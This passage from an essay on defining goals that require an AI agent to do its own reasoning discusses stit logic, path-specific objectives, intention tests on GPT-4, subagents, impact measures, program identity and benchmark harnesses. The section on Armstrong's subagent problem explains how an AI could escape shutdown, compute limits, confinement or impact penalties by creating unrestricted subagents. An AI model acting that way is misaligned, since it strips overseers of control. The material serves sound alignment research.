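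Worse, honest deduction may not qualify. If Anna sometimes slips, then some histories in which she starts deducing end in a wrong grid, so when she starts, she doesn't see to it that the grid will be correct. Belnap and Perloff accept that people seldom guarantee the outcomes that ordinary language credits to them, and they recommend combining stit with a separate expression for high probability. Anna's deductions then qualify, but so does Ben if he is reliable.

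The difficulty arises because stit describes an action's result but not the means. *Action theories* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, 2018) places stit among the theories that identify an action with its result, and contrasts these with theories, such as propositional dynamic logic, that also represent the means. A stit statement can mention the means if we let $\varphi$ be "Anna deduces every digit". Copying and using the solver then fail to satisfy the statement, as they should. But the logic treats that sentence as a unit, so someone still has to define what counts as deducing.

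Belnap and Perloff also define stit for groups. A group sees to something if its members' choices together guarantee it, even if some members are bystanders. A group *strictly* sees to it if no smaller group within it would have been enough. If Anna fills in the top half of the grid and Ben the bottom half, and neither could have guaranteed the whole alone, they strictly see to it together that the grid is filled in. The strict definition would suit a contest for pairs, but it doesn't measure how much each of them thought, since someone whose sole contribution was to hand over the only pencil could also be essential.

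### Direct and indirect agency

Santos, Jones and Carmo (1997), in *Action concepts for describing organised interaction*, separate direct from indirect action. An operator $E_a\varphi$ means that agent $a$ brings $\varphi$ about directly and personally. Another, $G_a\varphi$, means that $a$ brings it about either directly or through others. *A Computational Framework for Institutional Agency* lists rules for the two, including these:

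$$E_a\varphi \to G_a\varphi \qquad G_aE_b\varphi \to G_aG_b\varphi \qquad G_aG_b\varphi \to G_a\varphi$$

If Anna gets Ben to complete the grid, $G_aE_b\varphi$ is true. The middle rule turns this into $G_aG_b\varphi$, and the last rule turns that into $G_a\varphi$, so Anna has brought about the completed grid. The chain can be extended indefinitely, for example by Ben passing the puzzle to his sister. But no rule leads from $G_a\varphi$ back to $E_a\varphi$. Under a further principle for the direct operator, $E_aE_b\varphi \to \neg E_a\varphi$, someone who directly gets another person to do a thing has not personally done it, so $E_a\varphi$ is false if Anna directly brings about Ben's action. This principle presupposes that one agent can bring about another's action, which the stit theorem rules out.

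An own-reasoning goal requires $E_a$, while an outcome goal doesn't require even $G_a$, since a grid that no agent completed would satisfy it. This is the distinction the designer wants, but the logic doesn't specify what counts as an agent. Whether Anna completed the solver program's grid directly therefore depends on where one draws the agent's boundary. She did if the program is a tool, but her part was indirect if the program is itself an agent.

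Santos and colleagues also distinguish successful action from action that may not succeed. A designer can use this distinction to give some credit for a careful but unfinished deduction.

### Counting only some of the effects

Training needs a score, not a statement that is true or false. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a score that leaves out some of an action's effects. Their main example is a system that recommends articles. It can raise its score by making its users' preferences more predictable, and nobody knows how to write a reward for having the right preferences. They therefore exclude any effect that passes through the users' preferences from the score. A score can exclude effects that pass through the back of the book in the same way.

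It relies on a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows and no loops. Some nodes are the agent's decisions, some are its utility (the quantities it tries to maximize), and the rest are other facts about the world. An arrow into a decision shows what information the agent has when it decides, and any other arrow shows that one thing directly influences another. To calculate anything, one must also specify how each fact depends on chance and on the nodes that point to it. *Agent Incentives* (2021) uses these diagrams to find what an agent has a reason to control. Farquhar and colleagues adopt its criterion that a diagram allows an incentive to control a variable exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the utility.

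Suppose a contest form asks only for the digit in one marked cell. The agent's decision $D$ is to reason, to look the answer up, or to do neither and guess. $R$ is whatever its own deduction yields, $L$ is whatever it has read in the book, $Y$ is the digit it enters, and $U$ is 1 if the digit is right and 0 otherwise. There are two paths:

$$D \to R \to Y \to U \qquad\qquad D \to L \to Y \to U$$

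An agent gets the right digit with probability 0.6 by reasoning, 1 by looking it up in the book, and 0.1 by doing neither, so an agent that maximises the ordinary expected score looks it up.

To count only the effects of reasoning, the designer permits the path through $R$, blocks the path through $L$, and picks a default action $\bar{a}$, here doing neither. Each action $a$ then has the score

$$V(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,U_{a,\,L_{\bar{a}}}\right]$$

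This is the expected utility if the agent did $a$ but $L$ had the value it would have had under the default. Under the default the agent has read nothing, so $L$ is blank. If the agent reasons, $L$ is blank anyway, so the score is still 0.6. If it looks the answer up, the calculation replaces what it read with the blank. Since it hasn't reasoned either, it scores 0.1, the same as for a guess.

| Action | Ordinary score | Score with lookup held at its default |
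|---|---|---|
| Reason | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Look up | 1 | 0.1 |
| Reason and look up | 1 | 0.6 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

(Farquhar and colleagues define the objective as the improvement over the default action, which subtracts 0.1 from every figure in the last column and leaves the ranking as it was.)

A designer could also penalize the agent for looking up the answer. In this example, a penalty of 0.3 would be too small, because lookup would still score 0.7, but any penalty above 0.4 would work. However, she would need to know these probabilities to set the penalty, and she would need to detect lookups. The path-specific score needs no penalty, though it requires a good deal of other knowledge.

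In the table, an agent that reasons does equally well whether or not it also opens the book, so the objective removes the motive to open it but doesn't forbid doing so. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent may still affect the blocked variable as a side effect. In their simulation of article recommendation, three versions of the method reduced the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, and even a recommender that chose at random caused some, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw.

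The scores depend on which action the designer chooses as the default. If the designer had chosen "look up", $L$ would contain the right digit in every calculation, all four actions would score 1, and the agent would have no reason to deduce anything. Farquhar and colleagues suggest setting the default by simulating what a trustworthy policy would do, by applying a rule for how the blocked variable normally changes, or by freezing that variable at its present value.

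Awkwardly, freezing still lets an agent benefit from harm it causes by accident, as their smallest experiment shows. An agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, whom the agent can push into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and collects 10, while an agent trained with the person's position frozen takes the long way and collects 1. When the experimenters gave the second agent a one-in-ten chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the man in by accident and then chose the short way, which raised its average to 1.43.

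Farquhar and colleagues regard this as sensible adaptation, which may be right for the ice cream example, but it leaves a loophole in an own-reasoning goal. If a passer-by reads out the missing digit, the frozen value of $L$ now contains the answer, every action scores 1 again, and the agent can stop thinking. To close the loophole, the designer would have to hold $L$ at "no answer" permanently, whatever the agent has overheard.

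The causal model also has to be right. If the agent can ask another AI model for a digit and the diagram has no separate node for that, the digit may be counted as part of $R$ and earn full credit. A grid that the agent memorised in training is even harder to handle, because recall and deduction both happen inside the agent and $R$ may cover both. Farquhar and colleagues list the choice of variables among the unsolved practical problems.

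They also point out that experiments can't generally identify these effects beyond a single step, because an action may change something that then affects the result along both a permitted path and a blocked one. For example, once an agent has deduced two digits, its notes help it deduce a third, which is permitted, but also help it find the right puzzle in a book of five hundred, which is blocked. In a simulation, the designer can still calculate the separate effects if she makes further assumptions. The one-step Sudoku is much easier, because she can take the book away and count how often the agent is right. But if she can do that, she may as well remove the book permanently, so the calculation is worth doing when the agent must keep the book for other work.

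### Would the agent still reason if the answer were guaranteed?

A path-specific score is still only a training signal, and the learned goal may differ from it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a way to find out what an agent intends. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent once that outcome was guaranteed. Alice waters her plants so that they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intended them to grow. When Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

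With $\pi$ for the policy that the agent follows, $\hat{\pi}$ for an alternative and $Y$ for a set of outcomes, the central condition, slightly simplified, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_\pi}]$$

The right-hand side is the agent's expected utility under the alternative when $Y$ is fixed at the values it would have had under $\pi$. The full definition allows an outcome to be fixed in only some circumstances. It also requires $Y$ to contain nothing superfluous, which excludes Alice's car.

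Suppose two agents reason about the marked cell. Each has a 0.6 chance of success, and the effort reduces its utility by 0.1. One wants the right digit, while the other wants to reach the right digit through its own reasoning.

| What the agent wants | Utility if it reasons | Utility if it does nothing but gets the same digit anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The right digit | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| The right digit by its own reasoning | 0.5 | 0 |

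The figure is below 1 because the formula guarantees only the result that the reasoning would have produced. With that guarantee, the agent that wants the digit does better by not reasoning, so it was reasoning in order to get the digit. The other agent would lose everything it cares about if it stopped reasoning.

Nobody can read these utilities off a trained system, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which an agent intended an outcome if it changes its policy when that outcome is guaranteed. The two versions agree if the agent chooses the best policy under every such guarantee and switches policies only when it strictly gains. Ward and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4, a 2023 language model, by telling it to make a user say "banana". It hinted at yellow fruit and stopped once the user said "banana", but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead.

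For the Sudoku, the designer enters the correct digit and tells the agent that the entry is final. If the agent stops deducing, that is some evidence that it only wanted the digit. If it continues, the digit alone was not a sufficient reason for it to deduce, but it may have wanted the digit along with other things. Ward and colleagues discuss a donor who gives to charity to help people, look good and reduce her taxes, and who would keep her money if she could have only one of these benefits. She intends each benefit, though guaranteeing any one of them would change what she does only in combination with the others. Similarly, a puzzle-solver who wants both a prize and mental exercise might continue after the prize was guaranteed.

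An agent can also persist without wanting to reason. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. Similarly, a language model that keeps writing out deductions after someone has supplied the answer may have just learned to fill a page before answering, or it may be trying to earn marks for showing its work. The designer can test the second explanation by guaranteeing the marks as well and seeing whether the deductions stop.

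She can't easily guarantee that the agent does the reasoning. She can set a variable such as "the agent has deduced the digit" to true in the formula, but outside the formula, the deduction happens only if the agent carries it out. The nearest substitute is to convince the agent that it solved this very puzzle yesterday, perhaps by showing it notes in its own style, and that works only if the agent believes them.

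Giving a guarantee may also change other things. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 might not have connected the French text with the explosive until the user named it, in which case the observers were wrong about what it believed. Or the mention of the explosive might have made it give more weight to harmlessness relative to helpfulness, in which case the intervention changed the goals it was supposed to reveal.

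Telling an agent that its Sudoku digit is already on the form could just as easily give a misleading result. An agent that cares only about correct digits might deduce the digit anyway, because it distrusts the assurance or thinks it is supposed to check the entry. One that wanted to do the reasoning might stop if it took the remark as a polite instruction to do so.

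## Where the agent ends: tools, subagents and copies

Anna and Ben are two people, so the boundary between them was obvious. But an AI system can copy itself, rewrite itself or start another program in less than a second. A goal that requires the system itself to solve the grid is therefore incomplete until someone decides what counts as the system.

### The subagent problem

In *The subagent problem is really hard*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that switching off an AI achieves little if it has already created subagents that carry on its task. This is so even though an off button is trivial to install and designers may manage to make an AI that lets them press it. Many other restrictions can be evaded the same way. An AI that must finish a job within a fixed number of computer cycles, or a fixed amount of energy, can use a little of it to create a subagent with the same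 aim and no limit. An AI confined to one computer can stay there while it arranges for an unconfined copy. An AI designed to seek only a good-enough result may get it by building another that seeks the best possible result.

Armstrong concludes that creating subagents with the same motivation is almost always a good idea for an AI, whatever its motivation. An own-reasoning goal looks like an exception. If a system's goal is to deduce the grid itself, a subagent that deduces it leaves the goal unmet. Subagents could still help by keeping the power on or fetching more puzzles. The exception holds only if a subagent doesn't count as part of the system itself, so the designer needs to know what a subagent is.

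Armstrong thinks "subagent" is almost impossible to define. A subagent might be a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code that sit on different computers and occasionally communicate. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be a work of art or a slow computer. The best idea he has found is that subagents react and plan, so they would divert random events that would otherwise have large effects, such as a meteor heading for Earth. But an AI forbidden to create subagents in this sense would build ones that didn't react in the specified way. He also imagines an alien on an asteroid who will take over the solar system if and only if it detects no subagent on Earth. In that case the absence of a subagent changes the future, so the definition gives the reverse of the right answer.

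The designer of a Sudoku-solving agent would have the same problem on a smaller scale. If she bans any program that takes in a grid and returns a completed one, the agent can write 81 programs that return one digit each. She can't assume that training has produced an agent like Suits's Jones, who wants to reach the result without the shortcut and so has no motive to look for such loopholes.

One reader of Armstrong's post objected that humans are powerful minds and still find it very hard to make subagents. The reply was that people would be considerably better at it if they could copy their brains and modify them at will. Software agents are much closer to being able to do this. Simon Willison, a programmer, describes a coding agent that handed a search through his website's code to an "Explore" subagent and waited for its summary. A rule against using this subagent would be easy to write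 because the software labels it as a subagent, but Armstrong is worried about subagents that nobody has labelled.

### Penalising what a subagent does

If designers can't define subagents, they might still limit the influence of anything the agent creates. An impact measure is a penalty for changing the world too much. As Armstrong explains in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, every such measure is some kind of distance between two states:

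$$\text{penalty}_t = D(s_t, s'_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the actual state of the world at time $t$ and $s'_t$ is a baseline for comparison. Under the *stepwise inaction* baseline, $s'_t$ is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at the previous step. Suppose the agent builds a subagent on Monday and does nothing from Tuesday onwards. On every later day, the agent's actual behaviour is the same as its behaviour in the baseline, so $s_t = s'_t$ and the penalty is zero, however much the subagent is changing. The argument never mentions how $D$ measures distance, so it defeats every impact measure that uses this baseline. (It assumes a deterministic world. Otherwise some of the penalty just reflects chance.)

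A reader replied that this baseline is supposed to come with *inaction rollouts*. These compare the future after the agent's action and $k$ idle steps with the future after $k+1$ idle steps, for every $k$. The subagent's work appears only in the first future, so the agent should be penalized for it on Monday. The reader accepted that a penalty that concerns only what the agent itself achieves can miss a subagent, but thought that a designer could measure things that any subagent would affect. The reply was that the agent is penalized only once. A subagent also has much finer control over what it affects than the agent's other actions do, so even with rollouts, building one might incur a smaller penalty than any other useful action.

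A different baseline is the state the world would be in if nobody had ever turned the agent on. With this baseline, it matters whether the measure refers to the agent. The *twenty billion questions* measure compares the expected values of a very large number of facts about the world. It is non-indexical because none of these facts refers to the agent. The agent can't get around it by using a subagent, because effects count whoever causes them. An indexical measure refers to the agent, much as an indexical goal does. The *attainable utility* measure, for instance, measures how well the agent could now pursue some reward if it tried.

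In *Subagents and impact measures*, Armstrong finds that subagents let an agent get stronger than the penalty in an indexical measure would allow, but not weaker. The agent can build a subagent with an ability it is forbidden to acquire itself, but a subagent is no substitute for an ability the agent is required to keep. In one example from the discussion, neither the agent nor its subagent may press a red button, but only the agent is forbidden to gain the ability to teleport.

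This asymmetry matters because an own-reasoning goal usually combines a requirement with some prohibitions. For example, the agent must deduce the digits and must not read the solutions page. A subagent can't do the deducing for it, but can read the solutions and pass on a hint. The designer should therefore write the requirement about the agent specifically, and write the prohibition without mentioning the agent, for example by ruling out any route from the solutions page to the answer. Drawing the agent's boundary too widely weakens the requirement, because other systems' work counts as the agent's own, while drawing it too narrowly weakens the prohibition, because a subagent's reading doesn't count as the agent's.

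### The device

The simplest boundary is the machine. A designer could disconnect a computer from the network and count whatever happens inside it as the agent's reasoning. Contests that ban electronic devices use a similar rule for people, counting whatever a contestant can do in her chair with a pencil as her own work.

But if the computer also holds a solver program, that program is inside the boundary too. The boundary can also be too narrow, because a large AI model usually runs across many chips in a data centre. If its operator moves the work to other chips halfway through a grid, then on this view a different agent finishes it. The device is a good boundary only when the agent stays on it and the designer has removed everything else from it.

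### The program and its copies

If the agent is its program, it remains the same agent when it moves between machines. Kosoy and Appel develop a mathematical theory in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* in which an agent's goals can refer to its own program, regardless of which machine runs it.

Kosoy and Appel begin with a defect in the usual theories, which treat the agent and its environment as separate things that exchange only actions and observations. Physics contains no such division, so a physical theory needs extra "bridge rules" to predict what an agent will see. These rules, which translate, say, quantum fields into the pixels of the agent's camera, are complicated. An agent that describes the world from its own viewpoint also ends up taking foolish hypotheses seriously. If somebody throws a towel over the camera, it may consider the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever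 every pixel is black, because "every pixel is black" is a very short description in terms of its own observations. Kosoy and Appel's agent instead considers descriptions of the universe from the outside, and finds itself in them by working out where the universe runs its source code, and with what inputs.

That requires a test of whether a universe is running a program, which Kosoy explained in an interview on episode 14 of Daniel Filan's podcast, AXRP. The universe is running a program if it would look different had the program's output been different. Let program $P$ compute the digit in a marked Sudoku cell, which could be 4 or 7, and let a computer display the result. The screen would show whichever digit $P$ output, so the universe is running $P$. If the screen would be blank either way and nothing else would differ, there is no ground for saying that the universe is running $P$. Cases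 in between are matters of probability. If a faulty screen shows the true output 80 per cent of the time and the other digit 20 per cent, the two possible worlds overlap by $0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$, and the probability that the universe is not running $P$ is at most 0.4.

The *bridge transform* applies this test to all programs together. Let $\gamma$ be a complete list of what every program outputs, let $\Gamma$ be the set of all such lists, and let $\phi$ be a state of the physical universe. The agent starts with beliefs about which $\gamma$ goes with which $\phi$. The transform adds a third item:

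$$(\gamma, \phi) \;\longrightarrow\; (\gamma, \alpha, \phi), \qquad \gamma \in \alpha \subseteq \Gamma$$

The set $\alpha$ contains the lists that are consistent with the physical facts. If every list in $\alpha$ gives 7 as the output of $P$, the physical facts determine that output and $P$ is running. If some lists give 4 and others give 7, $P$ is not running.

Ordinary probability doesn't work here. The transform lets $\alpha$ contain both possible outputs only if the agent could swap one for the other, leave physics unchanged, and still have a belief that it regards as open. Suppose the agent gives each digit a probability of exactly one half. Changing every 4 to a 7 would make it certain that the output is 7, which is not what it believes. The transform therefore doesn't leave the output open, and $P$ counts as running even if no computer has ever run it. The same happens with almost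 every program. Kosoy and Appel's agent therefore has a *set* of probability distributions, which can include both certainty of 4 and certainty of 7, and it judges each plan by the worst case in the set. "Infra-Bayesian" refers to this way of reasoning.

The agent's loss function, which measures how badly things have gone, depends only on what programs output ($\gamma$) and which of them are running ($\alpha$). It can refer to the agent's own source code $G$. Kosoy's example is an agent that wants the universe to run its code with an input indicating that it is taking a nice bath. An own-reasoning goal fits this form well, because the loss could be low only if the universe runs $G$ through the deductions. Unlike Russell and Subramanian's utility function, this loss function can distinguish deduction from silent recall, because the two involve different computations. The loss has to refer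 to $G$. If the goal were only that the deduction run *somewhere* in the universe, the puzzle's setter would probably have met it before the agent starts.

But the goal can't require that this agent, rather than an exact copy with the same history, does the work. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, Kosoy and Appel define the loss as

$$L = \min_{h}\ \max_{d \text{ continuing } h}\ \ell(d)$$

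where $h$ ranges over the histories on which the universe runs the agent, $d$ is a complete life that begins with $h$, and $\ell(d)$ is the loss from that life. The maximum means that the agent assumes the worst about any part of a life that never happens, and the minimum means that the best-off copy sets the loss for all of them. If one copy deduces the grid while another idles, the idle copy's goal is met too.

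Kosoy and Appel call this formula somewhat arbitrary, and a designer could choose another. But no other formula would separate exact copies, because running $G$ twice on the same history leaves $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ unchanged. Kosoy defends this failure to separate copies in her interview with Filan. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies of an AI, but the count is less clear when the servers stand side by side, when a single computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays, or when its wires are thicker. She concludes that there is no such thing as the number of copies with a given history.

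A loss function can distinguish copies that have different histories. If the first message to each instance contains a serial number, then running $G$ on a history that begins with "7" is a different computation from running it on one that begins with "8", and the loss function can require the first. This fails if someone starts another instance with a false "7". Lewis describes what an agent wants as a property it ascribes to itself, which distinguishes even two perfect duplicates. The program boundary cannot do this, so it captures only part of what "I" means.

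Another limitation of the theory is that the bridge transform can never establish that a program is *not* running, because a more detailed description of the universe might always reveal programs that a coarser one missed. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it can't meaningfully prefer that a program not run. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle and admit that its consequences are odd. For a selfish agent, death is always the worst outcome and an extra copy never does harm. The designer could reward an agent for deducing the grid, but she couldn't penalize it for also running a solver. Kosoy and Appel suggest that humans may not reason like their agents, or that something in the formalism is wrong, though they don't rule out accepting the consequences. A later version of the theory uses a "conservative" bridge transform that removes the restriction.

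### The causal successor

Even if nobody makes copies, defining the agent as the program is too narrow if the agent learns. If training adjusts a few of its parameters between the first cell and the last, the program that finishes the grid is different from the one that started it. People also change while they solve puzzles, but we still consider them the same people. It seems better to define the agent as whatever continues the original in the right way.

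Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), study agents that can change in this way. They first place the agent's code and memory inside its environment. At each step the agent proposes its own next version, but the environment determines what the next version actually is. They then let the environment do the agent's computing as well, which gives a history of agent states the value

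$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\,w_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\,\bigr]$$

where $\pi_t$ is the state of the agent at step $t$, $\rho$ is the probability that the environment produces that state after the earlier ones, $u$ is the utility of the history so far, and $w_t$ is the weight given to that step. There is no separate term for the agent's choices. The designer chooses the first program, $\pi_1$, up to some maximum length, and the environment does the rest.

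One of Orseau and Ring's examples is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent begins as a square of cells, and $u$ is 1 for as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may destroy the heart, so the agent has to find ways to avoid them. It may drift out of its original square, and then its location no longer identifies it. Orseau and Ring warn that the boundary between agent and environment may quickly blur or disappear. After that, $\pi_t$ may be only a window onto whatever part of the world $u$ depends on. They leave "Who is the agent?" as an open question.

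So for an own-reasoning goal, whoever writes $u$ also draws the boundary. "Everything that the original agent causes" would be too wide, since it includes every subagent. The designer needs some form of continuity, and Kosoy and Appel use one for a different purpose. Their agent takes responsibility for an action only if the universe has run the agent on every earlier stage of the history leading to that action. An agent that goes to sleep and wakes up meets this condition, because its sequence of observations and actions resumes where it stopped, but an agent that somebody starts up with invented memories doesn't. They need the condition because an agent that can't trust its memory can't learn. It also excludes a contestant whose memory of having deduced the grid is forged.

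Continuity doesn't settle what happens when the agent copies itself. Suppose it reads the grid, starts a copy on another machine with all its memories, and then idles while the copy does the deduction. The copy's history has no gap, so by this standard the agent that read the grid has solved it. Now suppose an operator moves the agent to the other machine and deletes the original. Most people would say that the same agent carried on, yet the only difference from the first case is the deletion. The designer could count only continuations that never branch, but that would rule out a system that explores several lines of deduction in parallel and keeps the best.

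An agent that can rewrite itself can also get around the goal by becoming a solver instead of calling one. It could replace its habits of deduction with a routine that tries digits until the grid is consistent. Its history would be unbroken, so the right agent would still have done the work, but by the wrong method. No way of drawing the agent's boundary rules this out, so the goal also has to specify deduction.

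### The system with its tools

The widest boundary includes the agent's tools. Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the best-known argument for it in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, always carries a notebook in which he writes whatever he needs to know. He looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They say that if we would call a process thinking when it happened in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside.

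Clark and Chalmers don't count every object a person uses as part of that person's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because it is always at hand, he can consult it easily, and he trusts it automatically. He also consciously accepted each entry in the past, though they are less sure that this is necessary. A Sudoku player's pencil notes pass these tests easily, and a solver app on her phone might pass all but the last. But the notebook gives Otto a belief, while an own-reasoning goal requires a deduction. Clark and Chalmers make a similar claim about reasoning when they discuss players of the video game Tetris, who rotate falling shapes on the screen because it is quicker than imagining the rotation. By that argument, the solver's search might count as part of the player's thinking, but it still wouldn't be a deduction.

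Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) that a thing can be closely connected to someone's thinking without being part of it. In a later paper they joke that a pencil must think that two and two make four, because it was coupled to a mathematician. The ink in Otto's notebook refers to 53rd Street only by convention, whereas they think thoughts have meaning without it. They also argue that processes inside and outside the head are too different to belong to one kind. For example, people tend to remember the beginning and end of a list best, and notebooks have no such tendency. They allow that a mind could in principle extend beyond the skull, but deny that Otto's does.

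Their point about connection seems right, and it rules out any quick argument that whatever an agent uses is part of the agent. Their test for what belongs to a mind is harder to apply to AI, because philosophers dispute whether anything inside a language model has meaning independently of human convention. If nothing does, the test excludes the model's own calculations along with its tools. A designer who wants to test an agent's ability can avoid the question by counting as part of the agent whatever equipment it will have when she relies on it later.

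Recent results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the choice can matter. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, and people can solve all of them. To play, an AI model needs a harness, the software that passes it each frame of the game and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports results for the same model in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available. The percentages below are scores on the semi-private games at each reasoning effort setting.

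| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model's best scores are 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. These come from different effort settings, but the gap is nearly as large when both are at the maximum. With reasoning effort set to none, the model in the Provider Adapter still beats its best Standard score by 34 points. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model.

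That is true, but it doesn't mean that something other than the model solved the games. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's own earlier work, as Otto's notebook does for him, and supplies no moves or knowledge of the rules. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played without this help. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long enough. The model scored 13.3% on the public games under those conditions and 38.3% with both settings changed. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but the explanation is plausible. A human player who forgot her reasoning after every move would also do badly, and nobody would say that her memory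 solved the game for her if she did better with it.

So the best answer is that Astra solved the games in both harnesses, which tested different abilities. The Standard one tests whether a model can decide what it will need later and write it down. Both results count as the model's own reasoning if "the model" includes its record of its earlier thoughts. The higher score is still open to some doubt because ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so outsiders must largely trust that the preserved state contains only the model's own work.

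According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses that are built to solve the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that are open to every customer. This rule is also sensible for a goal that requires an agent to do its own reasoning, because an agent with a general-purpose memory still has to find the solution, whereas a harness that contains a strategy for the games supplies some of the reasoning.

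Chollet's rule is less helpful when the agent makes the tools during the task. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and execute code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program for finding its way, then added others for combat and for predicting the patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter. But Astra had to understand the game to write those programs. It did the work itself if its goal was to work out how the game works and win, but not if the goal was to find each step through the maze by its own deduction, because the maze program did that part.

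## Goals of learning and discovery

Some goals concern what the agent comes to know, such as figuring out how an unfamiliar game works or doing science. Nobody can list in advance the reasoning that a discovery will take, so a designer might reward the agent for what it learns instead of specifying the steps. Theorists have mainly defined this reward as either a reduction in the agent's uncertainty or an improvement in how compactly it can describe what it has seen.

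### An agent that only wants to know

Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible, without a teacher or rewards. He adapted it from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that learns about an unknown environment and maximises reward there. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) notes that knowledge-seeking agents differ in implementation from the corresponding reward-seeking agent only in their utility functions, so they learn and plan in the same way.

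Such an agent has a collection of hypotheses about its environment. Each hypothesis $\nu$ has a weight $w(\nu)$, the probability that the agent gives it, and assigns a probability $\nu(e)$ to each possible observation $e$. The entropy of the weights, $\text{Ent}(w) = -\sum_\nu w(\nu)\log_2 w(\nu)$, measures the agent's uncertainty in bits. Aslanides (2017), in *AIXIjs*, defines the information gain from an observation as the resulting drop in entropy:

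$$\text{IG}(e) = \text{Ent}\big(w(\cdot)\big) - \text{Ent}\big(w(\cdot \mid e)\big)$$

The agent has to choose an action before it knows what it will see, so it averages over the possible observations, using its own overall prediction $\xi(e) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(e)$. A few lines of algebra turn the average into

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[\text{IG}] = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\text{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi), \qquad \text{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi) = \sum_e \nu(e)\log_2\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

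The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one hypothesis's predictions are from the agent's overall prediction. An action therefore has a high expected gain when the hypotheses predict different results. When they all make the same prediction, the expected gain is zero, even if that prediction is that the result will be random.

*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) presents an agent called KL-KSA, built on this quantity, and shows that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take. People want much the same from science. An engineer, for example, would like to know that a bridge will collapse without building it. The designer still has to choose which hypotheses the agent considers, because an agent that considers every computable environment has as much reason to study the pebbles as the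 stone tool.

### One bit from the trench, one bit from a colleague

Suppose the agent has two hypotheses about the stone tool. Either someone dropped it while the layer was forming, or it slipped down an old burrow later. The agent gives each a probability of one half, so its uncertainty is one bit. It can cut a section through the sediment, which for simplicity we assume will show a stain if the tool came down a burrow and no stain if it didn't. Each hypothesis gives the result it predicts a probability of 1, while the agent's overall prediction gives that result one half. Each divergence is $\log_2(1/0.5) = 1$, so the experiment is worth one bit.

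Suppose a colleague has already dug there and will tell the agent whether the tool was dropped or slipped. She is always right about such things. The probabilities are the same as before, so asking her is also worth one bit. Once she has answered, the agent has nothing to gain by cutting the section. If asking is also quicker, an agent that values early knowledge will ask.

This goal therefore requires the agent to end up with the knowledge, but somebody else can do the work of finding it out, as when Morris asked the way to the Sears Tower. If the agent sends a subagent to dig and the subagent never reports back, the agent hasn't met the goal, because its uncertainty is still one bit. A designer could count only information that reaches the agent through its own experiments, as in a path-specific objective. Then that restriction, rather than the information gain, would make the agent do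 the digging.

### False observations and noise

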